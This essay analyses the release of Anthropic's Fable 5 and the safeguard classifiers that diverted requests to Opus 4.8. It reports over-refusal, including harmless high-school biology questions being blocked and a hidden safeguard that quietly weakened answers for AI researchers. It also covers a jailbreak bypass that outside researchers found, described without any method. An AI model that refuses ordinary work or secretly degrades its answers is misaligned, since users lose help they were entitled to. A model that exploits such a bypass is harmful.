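Anthropic could not yet reliably separate dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Opus 4.8 therefore answered most biology and chemistry requests in place of Fable 5. Other classifiers covered cybersecurity and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and promised that some biomedical researchers could apply for fuller access "in the coming weeks".

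The evidence for the cybersecurity safeguards was good but incomplete. Outside testers spent about 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, most of that effort went into Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Fable and made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short time.

### The limits that users could not see

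Another safeguard made Fable less useful for AI development without telling the user. Anthropic feared that other companies would use Fable to build equally powerful models with weaker protections. It described the safeguard only in the system card. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reported a "huge outcry". Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised that users would see every fallback.

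Anthropic had chosen hidden limits to save time. Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes longer. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and the company expected very few false positives. But a researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may give up on a good idea, and an outside tester can't measure a loss in performance that the developer conceals.

Dent (2026), in *Anthropic Backtracks On Policy That 'Sabotaged' Researchers' Work*, thought the episode looked bad for a company that prides itself on working closely with academics. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the limits. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, so its safety argument deserves extra scrutiny here. The company replied, in effect, that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that the classifiers should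 not affect the vast majority of AI research.

### The charge of recklessness

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report reached the government. The Commerce Department responded with the June 12 ban on foreign nationals. The ban included those inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

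A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the first warnings. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI. They also believed that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone who knew the method could use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, and the government had good reason to act quickly.

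A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials asked the company in their first call to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details. The source also denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. These accounts are compatible, because a company can refuse to withdraw a product and still offer to repair it.

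Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8 and two rival models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's summary of the evidence, and Amazon declined to discuss its talks with the government.

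Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. It adds that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. One official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, a condition Anthropic could not meet by itself, although it could repair its classifier.

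### Whether access is an export

Lawyers also objected that export law might not cover the use of a chatbot at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it needs a license for a particular export. The rule the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the department named no military-intelligence use for the models in its letter.

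Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" it. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. In 2016 the department's export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

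The government's best answer is that a foreign laboratory could ask the model enough questions to train a partial copy of it, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules on releases inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is helpful but not decisive, because Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts at distillation, which suggests that copying models may be a more practical threat than copying ordinary software.

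Other legal grounds for the order also looked weak. The administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model parameters on the export control list, and sanctions law exempts "informational materials". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. These objections concern the government's authority, not the danger of the model. Even if Congress authorized the same order, the dispute about the bypass would remain.

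### The return and the later versions

The government first let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, so the more dangerous version came back before the safer one. That order makes some sense, because Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos and could not vet the public. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

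Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If that is right, the classifier made Fable somewhat less useful to programmers for almost no gain in safety, though the gain was larger if the officials were right about the bypass. Bove points out that Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle, because the risk of another shutdown could have hurt its planned sale of shares.

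Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the method. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides could have argued about a score rather than the company's attitude.

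Users still complained that harmless questions triggered the biology safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026). On August 7 Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reached Fable, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then the newer Opus 5.

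The scope of the 85% figure is unclear. The August announcement applied it to all biology fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such requests.

The promised access program for biologists was slow to start. In late August, Anthropic reported that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the government, and that other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models.

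With Fable 5.1, people using Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for software flaws, though not write the code to exploit them. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. For the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes two verification programs, one for security teams and one for life scientists, that let them apply for looser safeguards.

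### What the independent scores measure

Outside testers had trouble measuring Fable 5's performance because some of its answers came from Opus 4.8. *The Batch*, a newsletter, collected their results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable refused, then counting every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused requests | Refusals count as failures |
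|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a range of professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable's score fell by only 0.22 points on the Vals Index but by 37.62 points on GPQA Diamond, where Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Each refusal can lower the score by at most one question, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of GPQA Diamond's science questions.

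Each column describes what some users got. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 normally took over automatically. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

The scores with fallback combine answers from two models, and the scores without it give no credit for Opus's answers, even good ones. The difference between the columns therefore shows how much the fallback helped. To measure how much the safeguards reduced performance, Vals AI would have had to compare Fable with unrestricted Mythos 5 on the same questions under the same conditions, but it had no access to Mythos 5.

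Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, less than a point above Fable's score with fallback. This small gap is weak evidence that scientists lost almost nothing, because the two organizations may have run the test differently and Anthropic considers it too easy to separate the best models. Opus 4.8 can also answer most of the questions, so the test would miss a real loss, as a badly chosen drug trial can.

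Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives a better idea of the difference. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. These were different tasks, however, so the diverted ones may have been harder.

The safeguards also prevented one test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want Anthropic to store its secret questions for 30 days.

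### Adequate for most users, but not for biologists

Anthropic's own results come closest to comparing the safer variant with the baseline. They also include Opus 4.8, the model people already had, so they show how much Mythos improved on it.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gain that Fable lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 3% |
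| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 70% |

Fable 5 was clearly adequate for most software engineering, but its Terminal-Bench result is less favorable. The loss of 3.7 points is within a 5-point margin, but the whole gain over Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points. The FDA's usual margin for heart drugs is half of the whole benefit, which here would have allowed a loss of about 2.7 points. The estimate is also imprecise. With 445 attempts for each model, the formula for separate samples gives an upper limit of about 8 points for the loss. Comparing the models task by task might narrow the uncertainty, but the test has only 89 different tasks.

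The average also hides where the loss occurred. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts. If they had no effect on the others, the loss on the interrupted attempts was

$$\frac{3.7}{0.209} \approx 18 \text{ points}$$

A programmer whose work often looks like hacking would therefore lose far more than the headline figure suggests.

In biology, however, the safeguards have blocked many harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology. They blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test was small, but the safeguards would have been unlikely to block all 15 high-school biology questions if they blocked fewer than 80% of such questions overall. Anthropic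 has since changed the classifier.

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a student using an app that automatically falls back to it would have lost little. In this test, the blocked questions produced an error message instead, which could stop a longer task. The main defect for students was therefore how the software handled a block, which Anthropic could fix without loosening the classifier.

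Professional biologists lost more. On the hard problems of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. That gap of 6.1 points would fail a 5-point margin, but the earlier Mythos Preview scored only 29.6%, which suggests that the test is a poor guide to what makes these models valuable. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos about 80% of the time. They work for the company that sells the model, but their preference also suggests that Opus was not an adequate substitute.

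### Whether an older model or a delay would have served

Under a necessity test, the question is whether the public needed Fable 5 when it already had Opus 4.8. For difficult programming, the gap between the models was far outside any reasonable margin. Fable scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a coding test, and Opus scored 13.4%. The gap was small for ordinary office work. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work, Fable was rated 1932 and Opus 1890, which means judges would prefer Fable's work about 56% of the time. Many office workers could have kept using Opus at half the price.

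The test rules out Fable for those users only if Fable is also more dangerous than Opus, which is doubtful in cybersecurity. When the safeguards worked, Fable gave an attacker no more help than Opus, because Opus wrote the answer. Anthropic's automated attacker also got much less hacking work out of Fable than out of Opus with its usual safeguards. The main added danger from Fable was a serious jailbreak, which would have exposed a much stronger model.

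Anthropic could also have held Fable back until the safeguards were much better, which it estimated would have taken "weeks or months". The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. But a delay would not have helped biologists in the meantime, since they would have used Opus either way, and it would have left everyone else with Opus too. The work might also have taken longer without real users, because Anthropic planned to use stored traffic to find false positives.

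The better argument for waiting is that a few more weeks of testing might have uncovered the bypass before the public had the model. Anthropic and the government could also have settled what would count as a serious jailbreak. Because the export order made Fable unavailable for 19 of those 59 days, users would have lost only about 40 days of access if the release had been delayed until August, though nobody at Anthropic could have known that in June.

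Vetted access would have met professional biologists' needs with less danger than an open release, but it hardly existed before late August. For more than two months, Anthropic offered most biologists no way to show that they needed the model, and a trade judge would not count an alternative that is only theoretical.

### Whether the safety was worth the loss

The price of the models does not count toward the safety tax, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. The cost to Anthropic is the business it lost through blocked requests, and the company has not published that figure. Mowshowitz's estimate of third-quarter revenue implies about $67 billion a year. Suppose the biology safeguards reduced this by 1%, or $670 million. With a disproportion factor of 10 and a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion, Anthropic would have to keep the safeguards if they lowered the yearly probability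 of catastrophe by at least

$$\frac{\text{\$670 million}}{10 \times \text{\$1 trillion}} \approx \frac{1}{15{,}000}$$

Anthropic believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anyone who accepts this could find a reduction of 1 in 15,000 plausible, though no test could confirm it. Under the British rule, a developer in this position must keep the safeguards.

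Two things weaken the case for such broad blocking. Anthropic thought that a determined and sophisticated state might well be able to get the unrestricted model anyway, for example by stealing it, which a classifier can't prevent. The calculation also leaves out the patients who wait longer for a treatment. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. If outside laboratories could work that much faster too, even a delay of a few months would matter.

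The August update shows that Anthropic could avoid much of the blocking once it had a better classifier. The update's safety depends on how many dangerous requests now get through. For example, if the launch version missed 1 in 100 dangerous requests and the August version misses 3 in 100, three times as many would reach Fable, but ordinary users would notice only that they had far fewer fallbacks. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier is more accurate or just more lenient.

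### Who had to prove what

Before the launch, Anthropic put part of the burden of proof on itself. It could not say confidently whether the model would significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it would. On the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, it decided a close call in its own favor, judging that the model fell short, but added the broad biology safeguards anyway. If those safeguards worked, an error in that judgment would matter less.

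The export order put the whole burden on Anthropic, without a published standard for it to meet. Comparing the cost of the two possible mistakes gives the government a better defense than the legal arguments do. The 19 days without Fable took away about 5% of a year's benefit. If leaving a dangerously flawed model online would do nine times as much harm as losing it for a year, a hold of that length is justified when the probability of such a flaw is above

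$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 9} \approx 0.6\%$$

A credible report from Amazon's researchers could easily have raised the probability that far, at least until someone had checked it.

This defense justifies only a short hold, but the order had no end date. The order also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to repair critical software, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable. A narrower order could have let vetted American users keep Mythos, which the government allowed them to use again two weeks later.
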